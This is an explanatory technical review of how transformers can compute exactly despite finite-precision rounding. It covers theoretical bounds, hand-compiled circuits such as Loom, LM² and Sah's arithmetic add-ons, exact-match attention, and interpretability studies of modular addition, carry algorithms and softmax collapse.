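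Even without rounding, a single token's influence on the output shrinks as the input gets longer. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a fixed transformer with L layers and an input of n tokens, changing one token other than the last moves the output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. For two layers, this bound shrinks by a factor of 60 between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens. If changing one such token, for example a digit, changes the correct answer, the model cannot keep a fixed margin on both versions of the input as the length grows. The rounding error in the logits need not shrink with the margin, so the flip condition becomes easier to meet.

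Their transformer omits normalisation, which could in principle restore the lost margin. Yang and colleagues describe a construction that clips every entry to a tiny value ±δ and then scales it up to ±1 by normalisation. For this to work, the normalisation formula must omit the small constant that usually prevents division by zero.

### Rounding as error correction

Rounding can also remove errors, as in the "7+5=" example, where it recovered the exact sum from any estimate less than one half away. An MLP's output changes continuously, so it cannot jump from one value to the next, but it can come close. For a value that should be 0 or 1, Yang and colleagues use a function equivalent to

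f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1/4) − 2·max(0, x − 3/4).

The MLP maps values up to 1/4 to exactly 0 and values from 3/4 upwards to exactly 1. A soft lookup over at most N positions stays within those limits if its gap is at least ln(8N), which is 13.6 for 100,000 positions. The target then gets at least 89% of the weight, so a stored 1 is read as 0.89 or more, and the MLP restores it to 1.

Such a correction stops errors from growing with depth, which was the main difficulty with worst-case bounds. Suppose each layer doubles the error it receives and adds 0.1. After three layers the error is 0.7, and a 0 may look more like a 1. With a correction after every layer, the error returns to zero and never exceeds 0.1. But the protection fails abruptly. An error of 0.8 turns a 0 into an exact 1, which leaves later layers no sign of the error.

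In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) apply the method to entries that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and correct errors of up to 1/4. They note that the MLP has to grow in proportion to the number of values an entry can take. An entry that stores a position up to 100,000 would need a staircase with about 100,000 steps, but 17 binary entries can store the same position with one step each.

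Yang and colleagues point out that softmax becomes exactly hard attention if e^(−g) rounds to zero, where g is the gap between the highest attention score and the next highest. FP16 has no positive number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gap of 17.4 is enough if the software computes the weights in that format. BF16 can represent much smaller numbers, so the gap must be roughly 90.

### Computing step by step at low precision

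Brösamle and Eckstein combine these methods to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can carry out any algorithm. The transformer uses chain of thought, writing intermediate tokens before its answer. Each of the main tokens records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. To read the tape at the current position, the transformer searches for the most recent token that records a write there. It uses binary search, with one layer per bit of the position.

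For a machine that runs for at most t steps, the depth and width need to grow only with log t, and the largest weights grow only as (log t)^(3/4). All the scores are whole numbers divided by a common factor, so the gap between the best score and the next stays large enough for softmax to separate them. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that BF16 would be precise enough for contexts up to about 10³⁸ tokens, while earlier logarithmic-precision constructions can fail at short lengths even in 32-bit arithmetic. These results don't contradict the impossibility results of Feng and colleagues, which assume a fixed number of layers and no intermediate tokens.

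The construction works only if its time limit is set in advance. Qiao and colleagues prove that no single finite-precision transformer can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with chain of thought. Rounded position codes eventually repeat, and small attention weights round to zero, so the rounding that makes a lookup exact can also give zero weight to tokens that the answer depends on. The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to, because it covers unlimited lengths and every real system has a maximum length.

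Brösamle and Eckstein warn that training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Transformers are hard to train to imitate finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states, although there are weights that would work. To see what training does find, the researchers trained small models to imitate a search algorithm for Sudoku. A six-layer model trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens performed poorly long before reaching that length. Adding two layers solved the problem, while replacing BF16 activations with FP32 made almost no difference. Precision did matter in Feng and colleagues' experiments, but their models had to produce a whole sum directly, whereas the Sudoku models wrote out each step.

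Short contexts also helped. Brösamle and Eckstein trained a larger model to stop regularly, summarise the state of its search and continue from the summary alone. Each segment had 512 tokens besides the summary. The model trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens without summaries, but it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which each take between one and nine million tokens.

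## Transformers built to compute exactly

Expressivity proofs describe suitable weights only on paper, but several researchers have built the networks, usually with a compiler that translates a program into weights. These compiled transformers are useful for studying exactness because their designers know what every number in the hidden state should be and can compare the network with an ordinary program that does the same job.

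### From a programming language to a processor

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Its networks are small and serve interpretability research. Sah (2026) points out in *A CPU Inside an LLM* that they also omit the normalisation that ordinary language models apply in every layer, and that this normalisation is a serious obstacle to exact computation.

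In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, also from 2023, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues put a transformer with hand-chosen weights in a loop. The input holds a program and its memory, and repeated passes through the same layers run the program. The basic version needs ten layers to execute its only instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is not positive. This instruction alone can express any algorithm, although the programs become long.

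In March 2026, Percepta announced a transformer that runs compiled C code. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes the network, which has seven layers and 36 entries in its hidden state and interprets WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set. The program enters as tokens, and the network writes the result of each instruction as further tokens. To add 3 and 5, it emits 3, then 5, then 8, with a record of how its working memory changed. Every intermediate value therefore becomes a discrete token before the network uses it again, which removes small errors. Tzamos reports runs of millions of correct steps and argues that the transformer executes correctly whenever the compiled program is correct.

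That guarantee depends on exact lookups. To fetch the value at index i, an attention head in effect scores every stored index j by 2ij − j², as in the hand-built lookup from the previous section, and takes only the highest-scoring entry. This avoids mixing values from different entries, but the scores can still become too large to represent exactly. Exact representation is guaranteed only up to index 4,096 in FP32 and about 95 million with 64-bit numbers. Rounding can also affect counting. To find the current depth of its working memory, a head averages the +1 and −1 changes over all t tokens so far, then multiplies by t. After three tokens the average may be 1/3, which has no exact binary form.

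To check Percepta's claim, oaustegard built a second executor with the same kind of lookup in *llm-as-computer*. The accompanying austegard.com post, *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, supports the claim. This rebuild is evidence that the method works, but it does not test Percepta's own network.

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends the looped design to 22 instructions in eight layers. It stores numbers as bits, with −1 for zero and +1 for one, and every instruction relies on the same subtraction layer. To find the bit worth 4 in 12 − 5, this layer takes the remainders of both numbers on division by 8, which are 4 and 5, and subtracts the second from the first to get −1. The bit is 1 if this difference lies between −4 and −1 or between 4 and 7, and 0 otherwise. Six simple units can test for those ranges, so the layer finds every bit at once without passing a borrow from column to column.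 Turkcan checked all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

The subtraction is exact only if its inputs are exactly −1 or +1. Loom's attention uses an ordinary softmax with the scores multiplied by 10, so the values it retrieves are slightly off. The third layer restores them to −1 or +1 before the subtraction. The last layer does the same for the memory and the program's current position, correcting any value within 0.1 of its target. With these corrections, the network gave the same results as an ordinary interpreter on all tested programs.

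Loom can fail without warning outside its intended conditions. One instruction searches memory for a value and returns its address. If the value occurs twice, attention averages the two addresses, and every bit on which they differ becomes 0, which is invalid because Loom encodes bits as −1 or +1. The compiler relies on the value occurring only once but does not check that it does.

### LM²: integers that BF16 can hold

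LM², the story generator that Chawla and Dhiman compiled into a larger language model, needs no such corrections because it stays within the range of integers that BF16 holds exactly. Its basic component is a gate that outputs 1 if a whole number z reaches a threshold t, and 0 otherwise:

gate(z) = relu(z − t + 1) − relu(z − t),

where relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. With t = 5, the gate works as follows.

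| z | relu(z − 4) | relu(z − 5) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 196 | 195 | 1 |

The gate is reliable only for whole numbers. An input of 4.6 gives 0.6, so unlike the correction step in Loom, the gate can pass an error on to the next layer.

The gate also fails for large numbers. Suppose z is 300 above the threshold. The first relu should give 301, but BF16 rounds that to 300, and the output is 300 − 300 = 0 instead of 1. At 302 above the threshold, the first relu gives 304 instead of 303, and the output is 2. A mirrored version of the gate measures how far z lies below the threshold. If the largest and smallest possible values of z differ by at most 511, one of the two versions always stays within BF16's exact range.

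Chawla and Dhiman designed the whole network around this limit. Each neuron in the first layer has 24 inputs: the last 16 characters of the story and eight characters from a memory. It looks up a whole number between −7 and 7 for each input and adds these numbers, so the total lies between −168 and 168. In the next two layers, each neuron adds or subtracts at most 500 inputs, each 0 or 1. The final scores of the 64 possible characters stay between −128 and 128. Any two scores differ by at most 256, so the circuit can compare all 2,016 pairs exactly to find the highest score.

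LM² is unusual among compiled transformers because the small network learned its weights from children's stories, under these range limits. The compiled circuit matched its integer version in a few runs of 300 characters each. For all other sequences, the argument that the two match depends on the range limits.

The network's memory records which character last followed a given piece of text, and it has 2,048 slots for each length of text. Different pieces of text can share a slot and overwrite each other, so the network sometimes retrieves a character from the wrong context, even though it carries out the computation specified by its weights without numerical error. A variant without such collisions predicted text slightly better, at 1.128 bits per character against 1.140, but the researchers did not compile it.

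The exact circuit adds 40 layers in front of the 24 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and widens the hidden state from 1,024 entries to 5,632. The combined model takes up 18.1 GB, while 0.8 billion parameters at 16 bits each would need about 1.6 GB. The generator predicts text less well than the comparison model from the first section, and its stories lose track of their characters within a few sentences. Wider layers and longer training helped only a little. Chawla and Dhiman suspect the integer thresholds, the 16-character window and the simple first layer, but did not test them separately.

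The comparison model is a small story model that runs inside QwenPU, a 2026 project by Divyansh Agrawal that takes a more general approach to exact computation. QwenPU compiles a processor into Qwen3.5-4B, and the processor executes the story model as an ordinary program. It can run any network that fits in its memory, but it needs about 25,000 Qwen tokens for each character of the story, whereas LM² needs one token. The story model's better prediction score comes from its original 32-bit weights, while QwenPU runs a 4-bit version.

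Adding an exact circuit can slightly change the behavior of the approximate model around it. The extra width should affect Qwen's own calculation only through BF16 rounding, but one of 16 greedy continuations differed from the original model's. In a version built on the 4B model, five of 16 differed.

### Approximate totals and exact carries

In the single-author preprint *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah adds circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication to two existing models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The circuits need no training. They calculate approximate values, then apply thresholds to turn them into exact digits.

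The approximation is a response to normalisation. Suppose a circuit stores the number 27 in the residual stream. Before the next layer, normalisation multiplies the whole vector by a factor λ that depends on all its entries and can vary more than 250-fold. The layer receives 27λ, which isn't enough to recover 27 without knowing λ. The circuit therefore also stores the number 1 as a reference, so the layer receives both λ and 27λ, and their ratio is 27 whatever λ is.

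An MLP has no division operation, so the circuit builds the ratio from many units with different scales. If r is the reference as received and v is the value as received, a unit with scale a contributes

(v/r) × x²/(1 + eˣ), where x = a·r.

Each scale is about 1.73 times the one before. The second factor, summed over the whole series and multiplied by a constant, is almost exactly 1, which leaves v/r. If λ is multiplied by 1.73, each unit contributes what the next larger one did before, and the total hardly changes. For multipliers between 1 and 1.73, the total varies by at most about six parts in a million, as long as the series has enough units at both ends.

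The ratio also makes copying between tokens more robust. When attention fetches a digit from an earlier position, it fetches that position's reference too. If attention gives the position a weight of 0.8, both numbers are multiplied by 0.8 and their ratio stays the same. Errors then come only from other active positions that receive some of the weight.

The circuit must turn an approximate column total into an exact carry. A total of 27 gives a carry of 2 and a total of 30 gives a carry of 3, so the circuit tests whether the total exceeds 29.5. Since true totals are whole numbers, the test is always correct if the error in the computed total stays below 0.5. Sah derives a worst-case error bound for totals up to 81. The table compares that bound with the test results and includes a separate circuit for division, which the carry guarantee does not cover. TF32 is a mode of recent graphics processors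 that rounds the inputs to matrix products to 11 significant bits.

| Format | Largest possible error at a total of 81 | Carry guaranteed up to 81? | Six-digit arithmetic, Granite and Qwen | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | below 0.15 | yes | 100% and 100% | 100% |
| TF32 | below 0.31 | yes | not reported | 73.9% |
| BF16 | 1.43 | no, only up to 28 | 99.17% and 100% | 56.1% |

In FP32, rounding accounts for very little of the possible error. Sah allows an error of up to 0.18% for trimming the circuit, or about 0.146 at a total of 81. Rounding dominates in BF16, where neighbouring numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so a total of 80 that comes out one step too low is exactly at the threshold of 79.5.

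With BF16, Granite still made only ten errors and Qwen none, in 1,200 problems each. As with the bounds in the theory section, the worst case seems to be rare in practice. But these scores cover only the tested problems and don't replace the missing guarantee. In the division tests, BF16 got nearly half of the 10,000 cases wrong and FP32 got none wrong, so it isn't safe to assume that other circuits have a similar safety margin.

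Sah also tried storing the circuit's weights in 8 bits. The weights vary so widely in scale that this rounding turns many of the small ones into zero, and the error rose to 37.4, far above the 0.5 limit for the carry. Compressing the rest of the model while keeping the circuit in FP32 did not cause this problem.

### Right digits, wrong answer

The scores of 99.17% and 100% count only the digits that the circuit produces while it is active. When Sah scored the full number in the text, accuracy was 90.75% for Granite and 99.50% for Qwen. The language model resumes generating text once the circuit has finished, and Granite sometimes added a decimal part to a correct integer. This happened more often with bare sums, where accuracy on the full number was 87.0%, than with sums inside a sentence, where it was 98.25%.

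An earlier version of the Granite circuit had a more damaging problem, which was that it emitted one digit at a time, although Granite's vocabulary has tokens for up to three digits. On 60 GSM8K problems, the model's score fell from 68.33% to 36.67%. It failed 19 problems that it had previously solved. In 18 of them, the circuit had calculated the correct result, but the model misread the unusual tokens, for instance as decimals or as several separate numbers. After Sah changed the circuit to emit the usual groups of digits, the score rose to 70.00%.

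Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Weight-Space Micromachines*, reports similar add-ons that the coding agent Claude Code wrote for small open models. One, a calculator, raised accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%. The add-ons sit beside the original weights and stay off until needed. According to Papailiopoulos, the model's computation remains bit-for-bit the same until one of them switches on, which is a stronger guarantee than LM² gives for its host model.

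Even with an exact module, the model still determines what to calculate and how to use the result. Papailiopoulos trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The model scored 80% with a set of modules attached and 68% without them. It also learned during training when to use a module and when to ignore a faulty one.

### Exact lookups that a model can learn

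The circuits described so far run in architectures that researchers chose for other reasons, and much of their complexity comes from working around softmax and normalisation. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) changes the attention mechanism instead. The new mechanism turns every entry of the queries and keys into −1 or +1. Each query then retrieves the value from the most recent earlier position whose key matches it in every entry, or zero if there is none. The mechanism doesn't average values, so attention can't blur as the input gets longer.

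Brösamle proves that transformers with this attention can simulate a word-RAM, an idealised computer that reads and writes memory cells of w bits each. The proof assumes floating-point arithmetic, so the guarantee accounts for rounding. The transformer writes out the computer's steps as a chain of thought, and the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of steps times w. The number of bits needed per value grows only with log w, regardless of the text's length. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it doesn't establish that a particular format such as BF16 has enough bits.

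A second theorem goes in the opposite direction and shows that an ordinary computer can run such a transformer with an amount of computation per token that does not depend on context length. The computer stores keys and values in a dictionary, so each attention lookup takes one search instead of a comparison with every earlier token.

Exact matching is hard to train because a tiny change in the weights usually has no effect on which key matches. Brösamle therefore starts training with a smooth approximation, gradually sharpens it, and switches to exact matching once the model is trained. The approximation's error is at most 2n·e^(−α) times the length of the largest value vector, where n is the number of tokens and α controls the sharpness. At the final setting of α = 10, this bound is about 19% of that length for 2,048 tokens and more than 100% for 12,000.

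Brösamle compared exact and smooth matching on a memory test in which a model reads pairs of tokens and must later recall the second token of each pair. He trained small models on sequences with only eight pairs. With exact matching, the models recalled almost perfectly at 4,096 pairs, while with smooth matching they worked only up to a few hundred. Setting the smooth version's smallest attention gates to zero largely restored its performance at 4,096, so the failures came mostly from small amounts of attention leaking to the wrong tokens.

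The exact models perform clearly worse than softmax models on ordinary text. Brösamle trained language models with up to 834 million parameters, and from 77 million upwards the exact models predicted text only as well as softmax models with 55% to 57% as many parameters. They were also clearly worse at finding a seven-digit number in long, repetitive text, a task the softmax model did almost perfectly up to 16,000 tokens.

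Training seems to be a large part of the problem. About 10% of the attention heads in the largest model never found a match, and training a smaller model on five times as much text improved its predictions but made its recall worse. When Brösamle kept the smooth attention and skipped the conversion to −1 and +1, a 77-million-parameter model did slightly better than softmax. The drop in performance therefore comes from making the lookup discrete, or from how the model learns to do so.

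### From construction to training

The constructions prove that a transformer can compute exactly, in several cases by passing approximate values through a threshold. They are not evidence that ordinary trained models compute exactly, because in each case researchers chose the weights directly or forced training to respect strict numerical limits, neither of which happens in standard training.

*Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (Roy and Karmakar, 2026) compares a constructed network with trained ones on one step of an algorithm that infers from data which variables influence which others. The constructed network, a transformer without softmax or normalisation, performs the step exactly in real-number arithmetic. In tests it agreed with a conventional program to floating-point precision. It also reproduced the program's mistaken inferences, since these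 come from the algorithm and its data.

Here the network has to carry real numbers from one step to the next, so it cannot correct errors by rounding to a fixed set of allowed values. Loom can correct a bit that has drifted to 0.95 because the only allowed values are −1 and +1, but a network storing real numbers has no way to detect that a value of 0.951 should be 0.95. Roy and Karmakar give an example in which an error of ε in one stored number at every step adds up to Lε after L steps.

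The researchers also trained ordinary attention models to perform the step. Within the training budgets they tried, these models did not perform it reliably or generalize to larger problems. It is still unknown whether gradient training could find an exact solution in the architecture that Roy and Karmakar constructed.

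## Small trained models taken apart

Researchers have reverse-engineered a few small networks weight by weight, and these are the only ones for which they know in detail what solution ordinary training produces. The best-studied network adds numbers modulo 113 and gets every answer right using values that are only roughly correct.

### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 keeps the remainder after division by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP units on this task. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon fitted those pairs but took about 10,000 passes through them to answer the rest correctly, a delay researchers call grokking.

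By then the network had learned to treat addition as rotation. Its embedding table turns each number n into the cosine and sine of 2πkn/113, for a few whole numbers k. Each k is a frequency, and it spaces the 113 numbers evenly around a circle. The attention and MLP layers combine the values for a and b into the cosine and sine of 2πk(a+b)/113, using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

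The output matrix then gives each possible answer c the logit

z(c) = Σ α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over the frequencies in use and α_k is the weight of frequency k. At the right answer every cosine equals 1. At other values of c the cosines disagree and partly cancel. The network never has to subtract 113, because a cosine repeats after each full turn.

Nanda and colleagues found that their network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of them from the logits greatly increased the loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the right answer. Removing any other frequency did not increase it. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with the formula's values lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The network therefore follows the formula only approximately, and on average its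 deviations slightly lower the probability it gives to the right answer.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) later replicated the result for 113 elements, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ran similar checks modulo 31 on networks trained with different learning rules. Those networks also relied on a few frequencies, though one spread its computation over more frequencies than the reference network did.

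### Why five frequencies are better than one

A single frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, since only the right answer gets a cosine of 1. But the closest wrong answer, one step away on the circle, gets cos(2π/113), which is only 0.0015 lower. BF16 numbers just below 1 are 0.0039 apart, so the wrong answer's logit of 0.9985 rounds to 1 and ties with the right answer's.

Answers that are next to each other on a circle can be further apart as ordinary numbers. For frequency 14, the closest wrong answers are 8 away from the right one, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of the 113 steps in a full turn. At the other frequencies, those wrong answers fall elsewhere on the circle. The table shows how far a wrong answer scores below the right one at each frequency, if all five frequencies have a weight of 1.

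| Frequency | Rival 8 away | Rival 16 away |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 35 | 1.990 | 0.038 |
| 41 | 0.181 | 0.659 |
| 42 | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| 52 | 1.418 | 1.651 |
| Total | 3.60 | 2.41 |

The wrong answer 8 away from the correct one nearly matches it at frequencies 14 and 42 but falls far below it at 35 and 52. No wrong answer has a higher logit than the one 16 away, which is 2.41 below the correct answer's logit of 5. The spacing between BF16 numbers from 4 to 8 is 0.03, far too small for rounding the logits to cause a tie.

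The trained network gives frequencies 42 and 52 about one and a half times the weight of the others. With these weights, the closest rival is 22 away, and the margin is still about half the highest logit.

The extra frequencies also protect the answer from errors inside the network. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring numbers are 0.056 apart, so an error of more than 0.028 can make one number look like the next. The fits that Nanda and colleagues report imply typical errors of 0.10 to 0.19 in each coordinate, so no single circle identifies the sum reliably. But the five circles together have ten coordinates, and in that space the two closest sums are 2.2 apart, so an error vector shorter than 1.1 cannot change the answer. The typical error vector in this network has a length of about 0.4.

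### An exact identity and an approximate sum

Networks can add on a circle in more than one way. Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), call the method above the clock algorithm and describe another, the pizza algorithm, which similar networks often learn instead. A pizza network averages the points for a and b. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, and the MLP then doubles its angle to get the angle of a + b. The logit becomes

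z(c) = Σ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where p is the modulus.

The first factor makes the method weak when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre and the signal almost vanishes. With p = 59 and k = 1, the numbers 0 and 29 leave only 2.7% of the full signal. At k = 2 they lie almost at the same point, and 99.9% of the signal remains. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel. A copy at one frequency can give a strong signal for pairs that are weak at another.

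Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the MLP doubles the angle. They studied transformers that add modulo 59 with constant attention, and started from an exact identity. If x is the angle of a + b and y the angle of c, then

∫ relu(cos(x/2 + φ)) · cos(y + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(x − y),

with φ running once around the circle. The right-hand side is the cosine that the logit needs.

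An MLP can only approximate an integral, by adding up rectangles under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. It computes the relu term at its own phase φ, and its output weights supply the second cosine. Yip and colleagues found this structure in the trained weights. Each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase, as the identity requires. At frequency 12, the phases were unevenly spaced but on average 0.054 apart, which gives about 116 rectangles around the circle.

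The identity is exact in real arithmetic, but the network approximates it with a finite number of neurons, so the result would be slightly off even with perfect arithmetic. The size of the error depends on the number of neurons and how evenly training has spread their phases. Yip and colleagues confirmed the account in another 150 transformers. They also found that the networks use secondary frequencies at twice each main frequency, which compensate for pairs that lie on opposite sides of the circle.

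### How many frequencies a network needs

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of one method. They compare this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

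No such split exists for 113, which is prime, but each frequency still narrows down the answer approximately. At frequency 14, the right answer scores highest, followed by the numbers 8 away from it, then 16, then 24 and so on. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of high-scoring candidates an approximate coset. Other frequencies produce different sets, and the right answer is the candidate that scores high at every frequency.

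They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. Suppose the network picks m frequencies at random and gives them equal weight. With probability at least ρ, the margin is larger than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.2, so six frequencies give a margin above 0.6 at least 90% of the time. A modulus ten times larger requires eight frequencies. The guarantee is conservative, since the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network would give a margin of 2.41 if weighted equally.

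In the experiments, the number of learned frequencies also grew logarithmically, for both prime and composite moduli. Solutions with one frequency exist, but training rarely found them. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding instead use every available frequency. For n = 113, there are 56 frequencies. When they have equal weights, the right answer scores 56 and each wrong answer scores exactly −0.5. Earlier theoretical work had shown that using all frequencies gives the largest possible margin.

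### Checking every input

A modulus of 113 is small enough for researchers to check every answer. Nanda and colleagues measured the average loss on all of the roughly 8,900 pairs outside the training set. A wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so a single one would have raised the average to at least 0.00008. The actual average was more than 300 times smaller, so the network got every pair right.

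The logits depend only on the final hidden state, so if a network is right on every pair, that state must determine the sum for every pair. The representation is therefore exact by the definition used here, even though none of its coordinates is exact.

Checking every input soon becomes impossible as the domain grows. Two five-digit numbers can form 10¹⁰ pairs, and ten tokens from TinyLlama's vocabulary of 32,000 can form more than 10⁴⁵ prompts. Running every input proves a model's accuracy without any understanding of its mechanism, but it is the longest proof. For larger domains, understanding the mechanism might replace enumeration. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues turned explanations of a network into programs that read its weights and return a guaranteed minimum accuracy. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025),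 a good explanation should both raise this guarantee and reduce the computation needed to obtain it.

The test case was a one-layer transformer without an MLP that picks the largest of several numbers. More detailed explanations did yield shorter proofs, and explanations that were more faithful to the network gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation replaces parts of the network with simple patterns, and each replacement leaves a remainder with no pattern. A proof must allow for all the remainders adding up in the worst way. Worst-case rounding bounds become useless in deep models for much the same reason.

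Yip and colleagues applied the method to the pizza network's MLP. They used the neurons' phases and weights to bound the difference between the integral and the sum of rectangles, without running all 3,481 pairs. Computing the bound takes work that grows with the number of neurons plus p, compared with the number of neurons times p² for running every pair. The bound is crude, since with 116 evenly spaced rectangles their formula would allow an error of up to 0.17, about 40% of the integral's average size. It is still informative because a wrong account of the MLP would probably not give a bound below 100%. Nobody has a comparable proof for a whole language model.

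### Carries in ordinary addition

In ordinary addition, where sums don't wrap around as they do in modular addition, a transformer that writes its answer from left to right must work out whether a carry will arrive from as far away as the last column before it writes the first digit. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), by Quirke and Barez, examined a one-layer model that could handle a single carry but not a chain of them. For 555 + 446, such a model gives 0901 instead of 1001. It carries from the last column to the middle one, turning the 9 there into a 0, but doesn't carry from the middle column to the first.

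In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 models, most with two or three layers, and added many long carry chains to the training data. From the accurate models they derived an algorithm that is exact for numbers of any length. It labels a column 1 if its digits produce a carry by themselves, U (for uncertain) if they sum to 9 and so produce a carry only when they receive one, and 0 otherwise.

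The algorithm uses a column's own class as the carry out of that column, unless the class is U, in which case it checks the next column to the right. The columns of 555 + 446 have the classes U, U and 1 from left to right, so the carry into the first answer digit is 1.

Quirke and colleagues found the parts of this algorithm in all 27 accurate models that do addition or both operations, although different attention heads implemented them in different models. Inside a head, the three classes appear as three separate clusters of vectors, so the vector for a given class varies from one problem to the next. The final stage removes this variation. When they moved the carry signal gradually from one value to the other, the stage that combines it with the digit sum responded as a step function. Training had produced the same kind of threshold that Sah and others built by hand.

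Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, independently describes a similar division of labour in small models. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second determines where a carry is needed and applies it.

The algorithm is exact, but it is harder to show that the models carry it out exactly. Quirke and colleagues count a model as accurate if it makes fewer than ten errors on a million test problems, so a model can meet this standard and still make mistakes. Even a million correct answers would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about three in a million. For five-digit numbers, a million problems is one ten-thousandth of the possible problems.

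The map of the circuit also has gaps. In a five-digit addition model, keeping only the 48 mapped components that mattered, out of 152, preserved 94% of the accuracy, while a random set of the same size preserved none. For subtraction in models that do both operations, the mapped components preserved only 19% to 66%. Most of the loss came from leaving out attention heads that can substitute for one another, because each had looked unnecessary when removed alone. Restoring about ten of these components in the six-digit model brought subtraction back to at least 94%.

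### When the output is a real number

The least-squares task is to find a list of numbers x that makes Ax as close as possible to b, where A is a given matrix. The answers, like the values in Roy and Karmakar's task, are real numbers, so rounding to a fixed set of values can't remove small errors.

In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on systems of 20 equations in five unknowns. The mean squared error stalled near 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a typical error of 10⁻⁴. Going from 32 layers to 64 made very little difference. Ordinary gradient descent reaches the FP32 limit, a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴, so the number format did not cause the stall.

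Multiplication seems to be a large part of the problem. Two-layer transformers learned to copy values and apply fixed matrices with an error of 10⁻⁸, but even an eight-layer model reached only 10⁻⁶ when multiplying two inputs. Liu and colleagues prove that one layer of softmax attention can't square its inputs exactly. The modular-addition network also has to multiply, because its identities contain products such as cos x cos y, and it does so approximately. A typical error of 10⁻³ would be harmless there because of the margin.

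The transformers had also not learned a general method. Making the target vectors ten times larger increased the mean squared error by a factor of 10⁸, whereas gradient descent performs equally well at both scales.

Replacing softmax attention with layers that can multiply exactly reduced the error, but only with a different training procedure. With suitable weights, such a layer reaches an error of about 10⁻¹³, but standard training stopped at 10⁻⁵, mainly because training on small random batches adds noise. With less noise, Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks to perform one step of gradient descent, and applying the network repeatedly brought the error down to about 10⁻¹³. Networks that learned four steps at once reached 10⁻¹⁰. No network learned the whole algorithm from examples of problems and solutions alone.

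### When rounding stops the learning

Rounding can also affect which weights training finds in the first place. Training on modular addition minimises the loss

L = ln(1 + e^(−m)),

where m measures how far the right answer's logit exceeds those of all its rivals combined. As m grows, e^(−m) becomes so small that adding it to 1 leaves 1 unchanged, and the computed loss is exactly zero. This happens once e^(−m) falls below the unit roundoff, which is at m ≈ 5.5 in BF16, 16.6 in FP32 and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. The signal that should raise the right answer's logit then also becomes zero.

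Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse and show that it can prevent a network from learning to add. They trained small networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, the usual technique for keeping weights small. Once a network has fitted its training pairs, it can reduce the loss further just by scaling up all its logits. This doesn't change its answers, but it pushes m towards the limit.

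With 40% of the pairs for training, the networks reached the limit before they made any progress on the other pairs. With more training pairs, they began to generalise but stopped when the collapse set in. The collapse came earliest in FP16 and latest in 64-bit arithmetic. To test this explanation, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows linearly, which avoids the extreme values. The networks then learned to add from 40% of the pairs, without weight decay.

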